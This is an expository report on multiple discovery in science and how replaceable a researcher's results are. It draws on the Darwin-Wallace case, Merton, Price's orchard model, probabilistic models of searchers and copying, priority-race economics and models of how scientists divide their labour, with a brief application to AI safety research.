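# Field size, crowding and the chance that a research result is found anyway

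## What does it mean to say a result would have been found anyway?

Researchers who work independently often arrive at the same result. This raises the question of whether someone else would have made a given discovery if the actual discoverer had not, and how soon. The answer depends on how many people are searching, how similar their searches are and how they choose their problems. It matters for judging how much difference a single researcher makes.

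The most familiar case is the theory of evolution by natural selection. In June 1858 Charles Darwin, who had worked on the theory for some twenty years without publishing it, received an essay setting out the same theory from Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist then travelling in the Moluccas, in what is now Indonesia. In *To Charles Lyell*, a letter of 18 June, Darwin told the geologist, who had warned him that this might happen, that Wallace could not have made a better short abstract of Darwin's unpublished 1842 sketch. "So all my originality, whatever it may amount to, will be smashed," he wrote. A week later, in another letter titled *To Charles Lyell*, he said that everything in the essay was also in his 1844 sketch, and that he did not believe Wallace had got the idea from Darwin's letters. Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker, who had read the 1844 version, arranged a joint presentation.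 On 1 July the secretary of the Linnean Society, a naturalists' society in London, read out both men's papers with neither author present, according to the society's *160th anniversary of the presentation of "On the tendency of Species to form Varieties"* (2018).

So Darwin was not the only person who could have found natural selection. Judging how replaceable his result was is harder, because it involves three separate questions.

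Wallace also found the theory of natural selection, so someone other than Darwin would have found it eventually. Someone else would have found it by the end of 1858, though Wallace's essay is no evidence that anyone else would have found it earlier. How much later it would have come depends on whether we count the private idea or the public theory. Darwin had the theory on paper in 1842 and Wallace wrote his essay in February 1858, so as a private idea it came to Wallace sixteen years later. As a theory that other naturalists could hear and read, it would have come hardly any later, since both versions reached the public on the same day.

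This report uses six terms to keep these questions separate. A result is *found anyway* if someone else would have reached it within a stated time had the discoverer not done so. *Result replaceability* is the probability that a result is found anyway. The *speed-up* is how much sooner a result is found because of a researcher's work. The *discovery rate* is one searcher's chance per year of finding a given result, if nobody has found it yet. A *multiple* is a result that two or more people or teams find independently. A researcher is *scooped* when another team, working independently on the same result, publishes it first, which Darwin feared and the joint reading prevented.

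### Why the question needs a date

Suppose that one other person is looking for a result and has a 5% chance of finding it each year. If the search continues at the same rate for a century, the chance that this person finds it is above 99%. Saying that a discovery "would have been found anyway" therefore means almost nothing without a date, because nearly any findable result would be found if people kept looking for long enough, even though almost none would be found within a week.

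An average speed-up can also mislead. Suppose a rival would have made the discovery six months later in nine cases out of ten, and fifty years later in the tenth. The average speed-up is about five and a half years, although in most cases the discoverer brought the result forward by only six months. The right figure depends on the purpose. For a vaccine during an epidemic, the useful figure is the chance that someone else would have developed it before the epidemic ended. For a result that yields a steady benefit every year, the average is a fair guide.

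Even a short speed-up can matter a lot. If every important discovery in a chain requires the one before it, finding one a year early brings all the later ones forward by a year. This holds only if the next step needs nothing else. If it also requires an instrument that engineers need two more years to build, the earlier discovery doesn't make the next one happen any sooner.

### The later version may be a different thing

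Anyone who claims that a result would have been found by a certain date must also say what counts as the same result. Darwin raised this issue in the letter of 18 June, consoling himself that his planned book would lose none of its value, since all the labour lay in applying the theory. In their cover letter to the joint paper by Darwin and Wallace, *On the Tendency of Species to form Varieties* (1858), Lyell and Hooker similarly justified publication partly by the breadth of fact and the years of reflection behind the paper's views.

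Hooker recalled, 28 years after the Linnean Society meeting, that there had been no discussion. In May 1859 the society's president, Thomas Bell, said the past year had produced none of the striking discoveries that revolutionise a science. By the society's own account, the significance of the meeting became evident only when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. So the short statement of natural selection, which Darwin and Wallace had both found, changed little in its first year, while the book that only Darwin was writing changed a great deal.

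The historian Peter Bowler's *Darwin Deleted* (2013) imagines how evolutionary theory would have developed if the young Darwin had been lost overboard in 1832. According to *Evolving Without Darwin*, Dentinger's (2014) review of the book, Bowler argues that evolution was widely discussed in Darwin's time but natural selection was not. He also argues that Wallace had neither the resources nor the inclination to launch a revolution by himself, and that Wallace's ideas differed from Darwin's more than Darwin's initial alarm suggests. In his view, a theory like natural selection would have surfaced only in the 1890s, through the statistical work of W. F. R. Weldon and Karl Pearson on variation within populations.

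That later theory would also have been different. Darwin built his on the "struggle for existence", which he took from Thomas Malthus's writing on population. The 1890s version would have drawn on the new science of ecology. By then, rival theories in which life climbs towards higher forms, much as an embryo develops, would have gained three more decades of support. Bowler thinks there would have been less conflict between evolution and religion as a result.

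On this reckoning Darwin's speed-up was more than thirty years, whereas the joint reading of 1858 suggests it was roughly zero. Bowler's estimate is one historian's reconstruction, and nobody can test it. But much of the difference arises because the 1858 estimate uses the date the idea was first stated publicly, while Bowler's uses the date when somebody had the means and the will to promote the theory.

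Scientists may even take up a finding only after it has been discovered twice. The sociologist Robert K. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that a published finding may go unnoticed until someone else makes it again. Two independent announcements are more likely to be noticed than one, and they help to confirm that the finding is true. Gregor Mendel described his laws of heredity in 1865, but they entered biology only after three botanists rediscovered them in 1900, so the second discovery mattered even though the first had already happened.

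### Forestalled multiples

Merton did much to turn this into a research question, but he gave his forerunners generous credit. He traced the ingredients of the idea back to Francis Bacon, some 350 years earlier, and observed that people had independently rediscovered the importance of independent discovery for centuries. He relied most on "Are Inventions Inevitable?", a 1922 paper in which the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 multiples. The list includes natural selection and the telephone, with Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both under 1876. It also includes the principle of hydrostatics, listed under Archimedes and Simon Stevin, about eighteen centuries apart. The list is good evidence that many results have more than one possible discoverer, but it is almost no help in estimating how soon the second one turns up.

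In 1961 Merton made a much stronger claim, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". He included discoveries that appear to have a single discoverer, which he called singletons and regarded as the cases that need special explanation. The historian John Hedley Brooke summarizes the argument by saying that singletons are merely forestalled multiples. Someone published first, so the others who would have made the same discovery never did.

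We can rarely observe whether a result would have been found anyway, because once it is published, other researchers have little reason to keep looking for it. People who were halfway there drop the project or turn it into something else, often without leaving a record, and people who would have started the next year don't start. To learn whether they would have found the result, we would need to watch them carry on without knowing about it, and publication makes that impossible.

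Merton's evidence included the way scientists rush to publish and quarrel over priority, as though rivals were close behind. This is weak support, because it shows only that scientists fear being scooped, and they can be badly wrong about how close their competitors are.

Unpublished discoveries are better evidence, because rivals kept working on the same problems. Many of Henry Cavendish's findings in physics and chemistry remained unknown after his death, and *Classics in Historiography of Science*, citing Merton, reports that other people made them again. Darwin left his theory of natural selection unpublished from 1842, and Wallace's essay arrived sixteen years later. The mathematician Évariste Galois died in 1832 and his main papers did not appear until 1846, but nobody seems to have reached his theory of equations in between. Three famous cases are not a representative sample, but the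 waits differ enough to make one wary of any general rule.

Merton's claim also sets no date by which a second discovery must occur, so it is hard to imagine what would refute it. Any singleton could be a multiple whose second discoverer was still on the way. Two years later Merton added a large qualification. Records of multiples usually omit people who worked on the same problem and failed. He wrote that nobody knows how many scientists, and how able, a problem needs before a solution becomes likely within a given time. A funder who tries to avoid waste by supporting only one team on each problem may therefore make an "inevitable" discovery unlikely. He granted that duplication can be wasteful on routine problems, which anyone who works on them seriously will solve, but he thought basic problems might need several teams.

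He also allowed for genius. In his view, other people would make all of a great scientist's discoveries, but it would take many of them to do it. A person can thus be very hard to replace even when each of their individual results is not.

### Discoveries nobody else was near

Merton was interested in multiples, but John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), is interested in discoveries that nobody else was close to making. Wentworth argues that multiples are useful for learning which parts of history were bound to happen, but that people who want their own research to make a difference should study these other discoveries. Lists of them are harder to find than lists of multiples, so Wentworth asked other people for examples. The examples included Claude Shannon's information theory and Barbara McClintock's finding that some genetic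 elements move around within chromosomes, which most geneticists dismissed for decades.

One person can evidently produce a highly replaceable result and, ten years later, a much less replaceable one, as Albert Einstein did. He thought special relativity was ripe for discovery in 1905, with Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already close. General relativity used mathematics that few physicists knew, and David Hilbert, who came nearest to it, was following Einstein's work at the time.

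Wentworth's examples are hard to verify. The best sign that nobody else was close to a discovery is a long gap before someone else makes it, and we can see such a gap mainly when the first discovery was ignored. But an ignored discovery did little to speed up later work. Mendel was 35 years ahead of everyone, yet the botanists of 1900 would probably have found his laws at about the same time without him. When other scientists took up a discovery at once, its effect is clear, but we can't see how close anyone else was to making it.

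### Why it matters for AI safety

The problem arises in practice in Wentworth's own field. *Safety researchers* work mainly on making AI systems safe or aligned with what people intend, while *capabilities researchers* work mainly on making AI systems more capable, whatever the effect on safety. Capabilities researchers far outnumber safety researchers, and both groups study the same kinds of system, often with the same methods.

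In AI safety research, a result that would have been found eventually may still have been found too late. A method for checking whether an AI system is safe is most useful before people rely on that system, so the relevant figure is the chance that someone else would have found the method by then.

The imbalance between the fields can raise or lower the chance that a result would have been found anyway. If only safety researchers would look for a result, few people could find it, and if one of them passes over the problem, it may stay unsolved for years. If the result would also help to sell a product, say by making a chatbot follow instructions better, a much larger group has reason to look for it, and a safety researcher who finds it first may gain only a few months. Other things being equal, that is a reason to prefer problems that only safety researchers would work on. The same reasoning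 applies to harm. A safety researcher whose result also makes AI systems more capable has brought that capability forward, though perhaps not by much if many capabilities researchers were already looking for it.

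## How does the chance of a second discoverer rise with the number of searchers?

Merton suggested that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators work on the problem. The number needed depends on each investigator's chance of success.

Suppose that N people search independently for the same result, each with the same discovery rate, h, which stays constant until somebody succeeds. If h is 0.01 per year, one searcher has about a 99% chance of finding nothing each year, so the chance of finding nothing in T years is about 0.99^T. If we divide the years into ever shorter intervals, this chance becomes exp(−hT), where exp is the exponential function.

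Now take away the person who actually made the discovery, which leaves N − 1 others. Because they work independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances, or exp(−h(N − 1)T). The chance that at least one succeeds, which is the result replaceability over T years, is

1 − exp(−h(N − 1)T).

With h = 0.01 and one rival, the chance that the rival finds the result within five years is about 5%. With nine rivals, the chance that at least one finds it is 36%, and with 99 it is 99%. The first rivals add the most: the first 14 raise the chance from zero to 50%, the next 32 raise it to 90%, and all further rivals together can add at most ten percentage points.

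In the formula, the chance depends only on the product of the rate h, the number of rivals and the years they search. Ten rivals searching for ten years are as likely to find the result as a hundred searching for one. A hundred rivals on a hard problem may be no more likely to succeed than ten on an easier one, so field size is not much use without some idea of h.

The rate h is hard to estimate. Suppose ten people searched for a result and one of them found it after ten years. The estimated rate for the whole group is 0.1 a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0025 to 0.37 because a single wait depends so much on luck. The chance that the other nine would have found the result within another five years could then be anywhere from 1% to 81%. A better estimate requires pooling many similar problems and assuming that their rates are alike.

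### Removing a researcher and deleting a result

People who ask what difference a researcher made may have either of two counterfactuals in mind. In one, the researcher never joins the search. In the other, the researcher finds the result and it then vanishes, so the others have to find it themselves.

N searchers have a combined rate of hN, so they wait 1/(hN) years on average. Without one of them the average wait is 1/(h(N − 1)). The difference, which is the average delay from removing one researcher before the search, is 1/(hN(N − 1)) years. If the finished result vanishes instead, the remaining searchers still have their whole wait ahead of them, and the average delay is 1/(h(N − 1)) years. With h = 0.01, the figures are:

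| Searchers (N) | Chance that someone else finds it within 5 years | Average delay if one researcher never joins | Average delay if the finished result vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 50 years | 100 years |
| 10 | 36% | 1.1 years | 11 years |
| 100 | 99% | about 4 days | 1 year |

The last column is always N times the one before it, because a researcher's absence matters only if that researcher would have been first, which happens one time in N. In a field of 100, the absence changes nothing 99 times out of 100. In the remaining case it delays the result by a year on average, so the average delay over all cases is about four days.

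Someone deciding whether to enter a field should use the smaller figure, since nobody knows in advance who will win, while someone judging a published result should use the larger one, since the winner is known. Even if deleting a famous result would have set the field back a year, a newcomer can't expect to speed up every problem they take up by a year. Over a career, the two figures give the same total. A researcher who works on 100 problems, each with 100 searchers, can expect to be first on one of them and bring it forward by a year, which is about the same as 100 speed-ups of four days.

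Both figures assume that a rival who has searched for five years is no closer to success than one who has just started. That is reasonable if the discovery depends on a lucky idea, but not if the project proceeds in stages. If two laboratories each need about five years, give or take six months, to complete the same measurement, the second result would arrive about seven months after the first on average. The constant-rate model, with a rate of 0.2 a year for each laboratory, gives an average delay of five years. So for predictable work, where rivals may be nearly finished, the model makes results look harder to replace than they are.

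### A thousand apples

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated multiple discovery with a thousand blindfolded people in an orchard, each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples. Any one person misses a given apple with probability 0.999, so the chance that everyone misses it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The number of people who reach for each apple follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counting rare events that have many independent chances to happen. On average, nobody reaches for 368 of the apples, one person reaches for each of another 368, and two or more people reach for each of the remaining 264. About 184 apples are chosen by two people, 61 by three and 19 by more.

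Of the 632 apples that were picked, 264 (42%) were multiples, meaning that more than one person picked them. Of the 1,000 pickers, 368 had an apple to themselves and the other 632 shared those 264, so each picker had a 63% chance of sharing. A researcher's chance of having a rival is therefore higher than the share of discoveries that are multiples, because each multiple counts as one discovery but involves at least two researchers.

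More than a third of the apples are still on the tree, even though there were as many people as apples. So heavy duplication in a field doesn't guarantee that the field is covering its problems. A coordinator who assigned one apple to each person would get all 1,000 picked with no duplication. Each picker would also be much harder to replace, since nobody else would be reaching for the same apple. So when the results in a field have few other likely discoverers, the reason may be that the field divides its work well.

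### When new researchers bring new problems

In the orchard, a picker's chance of sharing an apple depends on the ratio of people to apples. With 10,000 people and 10,000 apples, the chance is still 63%. With 10,000 people and the original 1,000 apples, sharing is almost certain, while with 1,000 people and 10,000 apples, the chance is less than 10%.

When a search takes years, growth in the field raises the chance of a second discoverer much more if the number of problems stays fixed. Suppose a field grows from 10 researchers to 100, all working on the same problems, and each researcher has a discovery rate of 0.01 per problem per year. The chance that someone else finds a given result within five years rises from 36% to 99%. If the number of problems also grows tenfold and each researcher spreads the same effort across all of them, the individual rate on each problem falls to 0.001. The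 five-year chance is then 39%, hardly higher than before the field grew.

Growth in a field probably both adds searchers to existing problems and adds new problems. Students who take up their supervisor's topic add searchers without adding problems, whereas people who arrive from another discipline may bring problems with them, and a new discovery can open up questions that nobody could have asked before. People also choose problems partly for their rewards, so newcomers may well join searches that are already crowded.

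### Easy results and hard ones

So far we have assumed that every result is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that results differ in their rival rate, meaning the combined discovery rate of everyone except the actual discoverer. If every result has a rival rate of 0.03 a year, the chance that someone else finds a given one within 20 years is 45%. If half have a rate of 0.06 and the other half have no rivals, the mean rate is still 0.03, but the chance is 70% for the first group and zero for the second, an average of 35%. The average falls because the popular results already had a fair chance of being found by someone else, so doubling their rival rate adds only 25 percentage points, while the neglected results lose all 45.

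A more realistic distribution has many results with almost no rivals and a few with a great many. One convenient choice is the gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive quantities in which a "shape" parameter sets how uneven the values are. If the mean rival rate is m and the shape is k, the average chance of a second discovery within T years is

1 − (1 + mT/k)^(−k).

With m = 0.03, T = 20 and a shape of 0.25, the average chance is 26%. At that shape, half of all results have a rival rate below about 0.005, a sixth of the mean. The value of 0.25 is only an illustration, but any spread in the rates lowers the average chance below 45%.

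The effect on waiting times is even larger. Rivals find half of the results within 23 years when all the rates are equal, but take 125 years under the gamma distribution. The average wait under the gamma distribution is infinite, because some results have rates so close to zero.

Because rates are uneven, a result that rivals have sought for 20 years without success is probably one of the hard ones. In the gamma example, the expected rival rate falls from 0.03 to 0.009 after those 20 years, even though no rival has become slower. Someone who then solves the problem has probably done work that is much harder to replace than the field's average would suggest. But if a new instrument has just made the problem easy, the solver's work is probably easier to replace than the average suggests, because everyone's rate jumps at once and the earlier years of failure are no guide.

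### Searchers who draw on the same source

Price's orchard model shows that chance can produce many simultaneous discoveries once people are searching for the same results. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton had argued in *English Men of Science* that chance could not account for such discoveries, and that they must come from a "common but hidden source". He was right that a common source can lead people to search for the same thing. Malthus's writing on population, for instance, led both Darwin and Wallace to natural selection.

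A common source can make each searcher more likely to succeed, and it can also make their searches less independent. Nakajima (2026), in *The Shared Discovery Paradox*, offers a simple model of the second effect. Each of N searchers copies a shared source with probability c and otherwise searches independently. On average N(1 − c) people search independently. All the copiers together add one more search, provided that there is at least one copier, which has probability 1 − (1 − c)^N. The expected number of independent searches is therefore

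N(1 − c) + 1 − (1 − c)^N.

If a share c of 1,000 searchers all repeat the same search, the field has 501 independent searches when c = 0.5, 101 when c = 0.9 and 11 when c = 0.99. In the last case, ten people work independently and the other 990 all repeat one search. At that level of copying, a field must recruit a hundred more people to gain one more independent search.

In Nakajima's main example, eight searchers look for a prize in one of sixteen boxes. Each receives a clue that names the right box 20% of the time, and opens the box named. If the clues are independent, the chance that somebody finds the prize is 83%. That chance falls to 66% if each searcher has a 50% chance of copying a common clue, and to 26% if the chance of copying is 95%, not much better than the 20% for one person working alone.

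The *effective number of searchers* is the number of fully independent searchers who would have the same chance of success. It is slightly lower than the expected number of separate searches. At 50% copying, the eight people make five separate searches on average, but their 66% chance of success matches that of about 4.8 independent searchers. The two numbers differ because the number of copiers varies, and an extra independent search adds less to the chance of success when there are already many.

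Copying on this scale may be hard to notice. In the model, the correlation between two people's successes is c squared, so if everyone copies half the time, the correlation is only 0.25. An observer might reasonably call that modest, even though copying has removed nearly half of the independent searches.

Good information can reduce the number of separate searches too. Suppose the eight people pool their clues and all open the box that most clues name. That box is right 38% of the time, which is more often than any single clue, but the group's chance of success falls from 83% to 38%. Ignoring the clues and opening eight different boxes would give them a 50% chance. If a coordinator uses the pooled clues to send them to the eight most promising boxes, the chance is 86%. A research field whose members all follow the approach they agree is best may be in the same position as the group that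 opens a single box.

How replaceable a discoverer was depends heavily on whether they were one of the copiers. If the result came from the shared source, many other people had the same lead, and one of them would probably have found it soon. If it came from an independent line of work, the discoverer had far fewer rivals than the number of searchers would imply. Take 100 searchers with a discovery rate of 0.01 and a 90% chance of copying. The other 99 are equivalent to about 11 independent searchers, so the chance that one of them finds the result within five years is roughly 40%, compared with 99% if they all worked independently.

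A field can therefore produce many multiple discoveries and still have a small effective number of searchers. If 990 people find the same result, that result is heavily duplicated, but hardly anyone is looking for the others. Frequent duplication on popular problems is therefore weak evidence that someone else would have found an unusual result, whether the searchers are people trained in the same methods or AI agents that converge on the same ideas.

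### Testing the model on lists of multiples

Historians can check the orchard model because it predicts how many multiples should have two discoverers, how many three, and so on. *Abstracts 1-199*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton's catalogue of his own papers, reports a 1978 study in which the Poisson distribution accounted for almost all of the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. A 1979 study of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors supported chance most strongly as the explanation, followed by the spirit of the times and then individual genius.

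Simonton concluded that if the Poisson distribution holds, more than a third of possible discoveries are "nulltons", which nobody makes, like the 368 apples left on Price's tree. This is awkward for the view that discoveries are inevitable. Lists of multiples leave out both nulltons and discoveries with only one discoverer, so the estimate comes from fitting a curve to the pairs, triples and larger groups and extending it down to zero. In 1986 Simonton ran six computer simulations, adding complications such as communication between scientists and differences in the chance of success. All six produced the same distribution of multiples but different proportions of nulltons. A model can therefore fit the lists very well and still be wrong about how often a result has no other discoverer.

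The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected that scientists hear of each other's discoveries and stop looking, so each discovery should make a repeat less likely. They proposed a "negative contagious" Poisson distribution, which has a variance smaller than its mean, whereas in a simple Poisson distribution the two are equal. Simonton replied that the mean and variance were nearly equal in three data sets, and that the variance was slightly larger, as if one discovery made another slightly more likely.

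That slight excess could arise because discoveries encourage each other (positive contagion) or because results differ in their rates of discovery. If each result has its own constant rate and those rates follow a gamma distribution, the counts are distributed exactly as they would be under positive contagion. We therefore can't distinguish the two explanations from a list that records only how many people made each discovery.

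A larger test of the Poisson model had a different result. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) compared the model with four datasets: Merton's 264 multiples, 1,434 compiled by Simonton, 880 from a database of protein structures and 624 that they identified from citations. All four had long tails, with more discoveries made many times over than a Poisson distribution predicts. They report no statistic for how much better a long-tailed curve fits.

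Simonton's result and theirs are easier to reconcile than they look. In Price's orchard, fewer than one apple in a thousand has six or more hands on it. Pairs and triples make up most of a list of multiple discoveries, so the list can match the Poisson distribution closely there and still contain several discoveries with six or more discoverers. Those few would barely affect the overall fit, but they are strong evidence against a single common rate. Either varying rates or copying would produce them.

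The citation data are the most novel part of the test and the hardest to interpret. Li and colleagues used a "disruption" score, which compares three groups of later papers: those that cite a given paper but none of its references, those that cite both, and those that cite only the references. The score is the first number minus the second, divided by the total of all three. It is high when later authors cite the new paper and stop citing the work it built on. Li and colleagues argue that a paper with a high score has mainly displaced its most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. They selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and looked for those that shared a most-cited reference. They counted papers that displaced the same predecessor as discoveries of the same thing.

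This method can show, over more than a century of journals and without relying on historians' favourite examples, that influential successors cluster around certain earlier papers, but not that the successors were equivalent. In support of the method, Li and colleagues found that high-scoring papers shared a field with their most-cited reference 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% expected by chance. But the fields are as broad as molecular biology, in which two researchers may be solving quite different problems.

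The method also doesn't check that the authors worked independently. One of the paper's examples pairs James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the double helix structure of DNA with Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's paper from the same year. Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray data before they finished their model, so this is a poor example of two independent discoveries. The method can also miss real multiple discoveries, because both papers need at least 100 citations and a scooped researcher's paper may receive far fewer.

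Li and colleagues' counts do not establish their conclusion that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions and come in multiples rather than singly. The 624 multiples would need to contain about ten papers each for even half of the 12,564 papers to belong to one. If the long tails arise because some results are much easier to find than others, they are evidence against the conclusion. For a given average number of discoverers per result, the more discoverers crowd onto a few popular results, the fewer are left to find the rest.

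## Why do researchers crowd onto some problems and leave others empty?

The rewards for solving a problem affect how many researchers choose to work on it. In most sciences, whoever publishes a discovery first gets almost all the credit, and a patent likewise goes to one winner. Such a contest is called a *priority race*. Economists have modelled these races since the 1970s, mainly to find out whether too many people enter them.

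Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, described a race among identical firms. Each firm pays a sum at the start for a constant chance per year of making the discovery, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. More firms bring the discovery forward, even though each firm spends less when it has more rivals. Loury concluded that more firms enter than would be best for society.

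A year later Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, added running costs that firms pay until somebody wins. In their model firms spend more when they have more rivals, the reverse of what Loury found. A firm in a crowded race will probably lose, which makes money paid at the start a worse bet, but the race also ends sooner, so the firm pays running costs for less time. In both models, too many firms enter.

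### How a race fills up

The simplest version has no running costs. The first finder receives a prize V, each entrant pays F to start, and each has the same discovery rate h. Entrants value the prize less the longer they must wait for it, with a discount rate of r per year.

As before, the chance that none of N searchers has succeeded by time t is exp(−Nht). A given entrant then has a chance h per year of winning, and a prize won at time t is worth V exp(−rt) today. Adding this up over all future times gives each entrant an expected reward of

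Vh / (r + Nh).

People keep entering while this is more than F, so entry stops at

N = V/F − r/h.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, entry costs 5, and h and r are both 0.05. Then 19 people enter, and each expects a reward of 5, equal to the cost of entry.

To see how many entrants would be best for society, assume for now that the prize equals the full social value of the result:

| Entrants | Average wait | Value of the result, allowing for the wait | Total cost of entry | Net value |
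|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 3 | 6.7 years | 75 | 15 | 60 |
| 4 | 5 years | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| 10 | 2 years | 91 | 50 | 41 |
| 19 | 1.05 years | 95 | 95 | 0 |

Three or four entrants would be best. The other fifteen or so bring the result forward by several years, but that gain is worth only 15 to 20 and costs 75 to 80. By the time entry stops, the entrants' combined costs equal the whole value of the discovery.

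People enter anyway because most of what they expect to win would otherwise have gone to someone else. If a twentieth person joined, their expected reward would be 4.76. The other 19 would each lose 0.24, or 4.52 in all, so the newcomer would add only 0.24 to the total. In general, an extra entrant's value to society is a fraction r/(r + Nh) of their private reward, which here is 5%. Each extra researcher adds less as more people work on the same problem, an effect called *crowding*. The private reward also falls, but much more slowly.

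### Who steps in when someone leaves

In a race like this, both the researchers and the result are easy to replace. If one of the 19 never entered and nobody took their place, the discovery would come about three weeks later on average. But with only 18 entrants, one more could join and break even, so someone else has a reason to enter, and if they do, the expected date stays the same. If the winner's result were lost, the other 18 would have a 59% chance of finding it within a year and a 99% chance within five.

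When the finder gets little or no reward, a problem can be left empty. A lone entrant expects half the prize, after allowing for the wait, so a prize below 10 attracts nobody. The result may still be worth 100 to society. It might be a check on somebody else's experiment, a treatment for a disease that only poor people catch, or a test of an AI system's safety that no customer will pay for. Someone who works on it anyway, out of curiosity or concern, adds 50 before costs, about 200 times as much as the twentieth entrant in the race. If that person leaves, nobody has a reason to replace them.

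This argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that potential entrants know about the prize. This was true of DNA's structure, since several groups knew that the problem was important and were working on it. The biologist Peter Medawar thought that if Watson and Crick had not found the double helix, someone else would have, "almost certainly Linus Pauling, and almost certainly very soon". Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), who quote this in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, also give an example in which organizations had the ability but lacked the knowledge. Two historians of electronics, Ernest Braun and Stuart MacDonald, judged that by the end of 1947 perhaps twenty-five organizations could have made a transistor once they knew that such a thing was possible. Although they had the ability, evidently not all of them tried.

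Far fewer researchers enter a race when they underestimate the prize. If they think a result worth 100 will bring them only 20, three enter instead of 19. If they have never thought of the problem, nobody enters. Free entry is therefore a poor guide to discoveries such as Shannon's information theory, where part of the achievement was seeing that there was a problem to solve.

The second assumption is that all scientists are equally good. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) drops this assumption and lets them differ in "scientific capital", which covers ability, money, equipment and contacts. In one example, Alice has 10 units of capital, Bob has 5 and Carol has 4, and each scientist's discovery rate is proportional to their capital. All three could try to decipher a newly found prehistoric inscription. The prize is 20, the other work they give up is worth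 5 in total, and starting takes another 4 from each entrant. Alice and Bob enter. Carol stays out because, as a third entrant, she would expect a reward of only 3.2, less than the 4 that starting would take.

Carol enters if either Bob or Alice leaves, but the average time to a solution rises by only 7% when she replaces Bob, compared with 67% when she replaces Alice. If nobody replaced Alice, the average time would triple. Bergstrom and colleagues expect the strongest scientists to enter and the rest to stay out, so a replacement will usually be weaker than the person who left. The gap in ability is small when the weakest entrant leaves and can be large when the best one does.

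The third assumption is that people can enter quickly. This matters little in the race with 19 entrants, where 18 remain if one leaves. With three entrants, the average wait is 6.7 years, and it rises to 10 if one leaves for good. If a replacement joins after two years of training, the average is 7.3 years. So slow entry matters most in small fields, where each departure lengthens the wait most.

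### Several routes to one result

In these models, every entrant does the same kind of search. Philosophers of science have asked whether the same reward system leads enough people to try each option when a problem has several possible solutions or methods.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) argued that ambitious scientists may spread themselves across methods better than high-minded ones. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a "very important molecule". They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. Chemists who care only about using the better method all choose X-rays, so nobody finds the structure if X-rays cannot reveal it.

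Suppose there are 30 chemists. With unlimited effort, X-rays would succeed with probability 60% and model-building with probability 30%, and only one of the two can work. In Kitcher's formula, n people achieve a fraction 1 − exp(−kn) of a method's potential. If k is 0.5, five people achieve 92% of it. The high-minded chemists together have a 60% chance of success.

Now suppose the chemists want a prize for being first. If 20 use X-rays and 10 build models, each person in either group has about a 3% chance of winning it, so nobody gains by switching. Together the two groups have a 90% chance of finding the structure, almost exactly what a planner could achieve by sending 16 people to one method and 14 to the other.

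Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, used this kind of reasoning to explain why science rewards only the first discoverer. If a second discovery of the same result benefits society little, rewarding it little can steer researchers towards approaches where they are more useful.

The arrangement can fail when a method needs a critical mass. Suppose 40 chemists all use X-rays, and model-building needs ten people to reach its full potential. Under another of Kitcher's formulas, a chemist who left alone to build models would have a 0.8% chance of the prize, compared with 1.5% for staying, so nobody leaves. If the head of a laboratory moved ten people at once, each would have a 3% chance, and others would then want to join them. Kitcher concluded that some autocracy in laboratories could help a field change direction. It also follows that the person who starts such a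 group may be very hard to replace, even in a large field, though its later members are not.

Scientists in these models must also know roughly how many people are pursuing each method and how likely it is to work. Kitcher defended this as an idealization of judgements scientists already make, such as that too many people are using a method. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of his own research, Michael Weisberg reports that when he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions, Kitcher's and Strevens's models behaved quite differently. The models therefore show that a race for credit can spread people across approaches, but they don't give much reason to think the resulting split is close to the best one.

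### Why rivals choose similar projects

Dasgupta and Maskin were less optimistic about the same incentive. They found that two rival laboratories would choose projects that were more similar than would be best for society.

Suppose two laboratories are working on the same problem. The standard approach has a 50% chance of working, and if it works for one laboratory it works for both. If both use it, the chance of a solution is 50%, and each laboratory has a 25% chance of being first. An unusual approach has an independent 30% chance of working. If one laboratory switches to it, the chance that somebody solves the problem rises to 65%. But the laboratory that switches has only a 22.5% chance of being first, assuming each is equally likely to be first when both succeed, so a laboratory that wants to be first stays with the standard approach.

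When a laboratory switches to a different approach, the benefit goes to its rival, whose chance of winning rises from 25% to 42.5%. The switch makes it more likely that one of the two will succeed when the other fails. Society wants this, but a laboratory has no reason to value it when its rival is the one that succeeds.

Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither firms nor society preferred correlated projects as such. In the example, a laboratory would switch if the unusual approach were as promising as the standard one, because its chance of winning would rise to 37.5%. The bias arises when the unusual approach has a disadvantage, such as a lower chance of success or extra spending on equipment. This is probably the usual case, since approaches tend to become standard because they have some advantage.

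Kitcher's optimism and Dasgupta and Maskin's pessimism are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Prize-seekers spread out more than the scientists Kitcher compared them with, who would all choose the same method, but less than in the best possible arrangement, which Dasgupta and Maskin used as their standard. Even in the example with 30 chemists, 20 choose the more promising method when the best number is 16.

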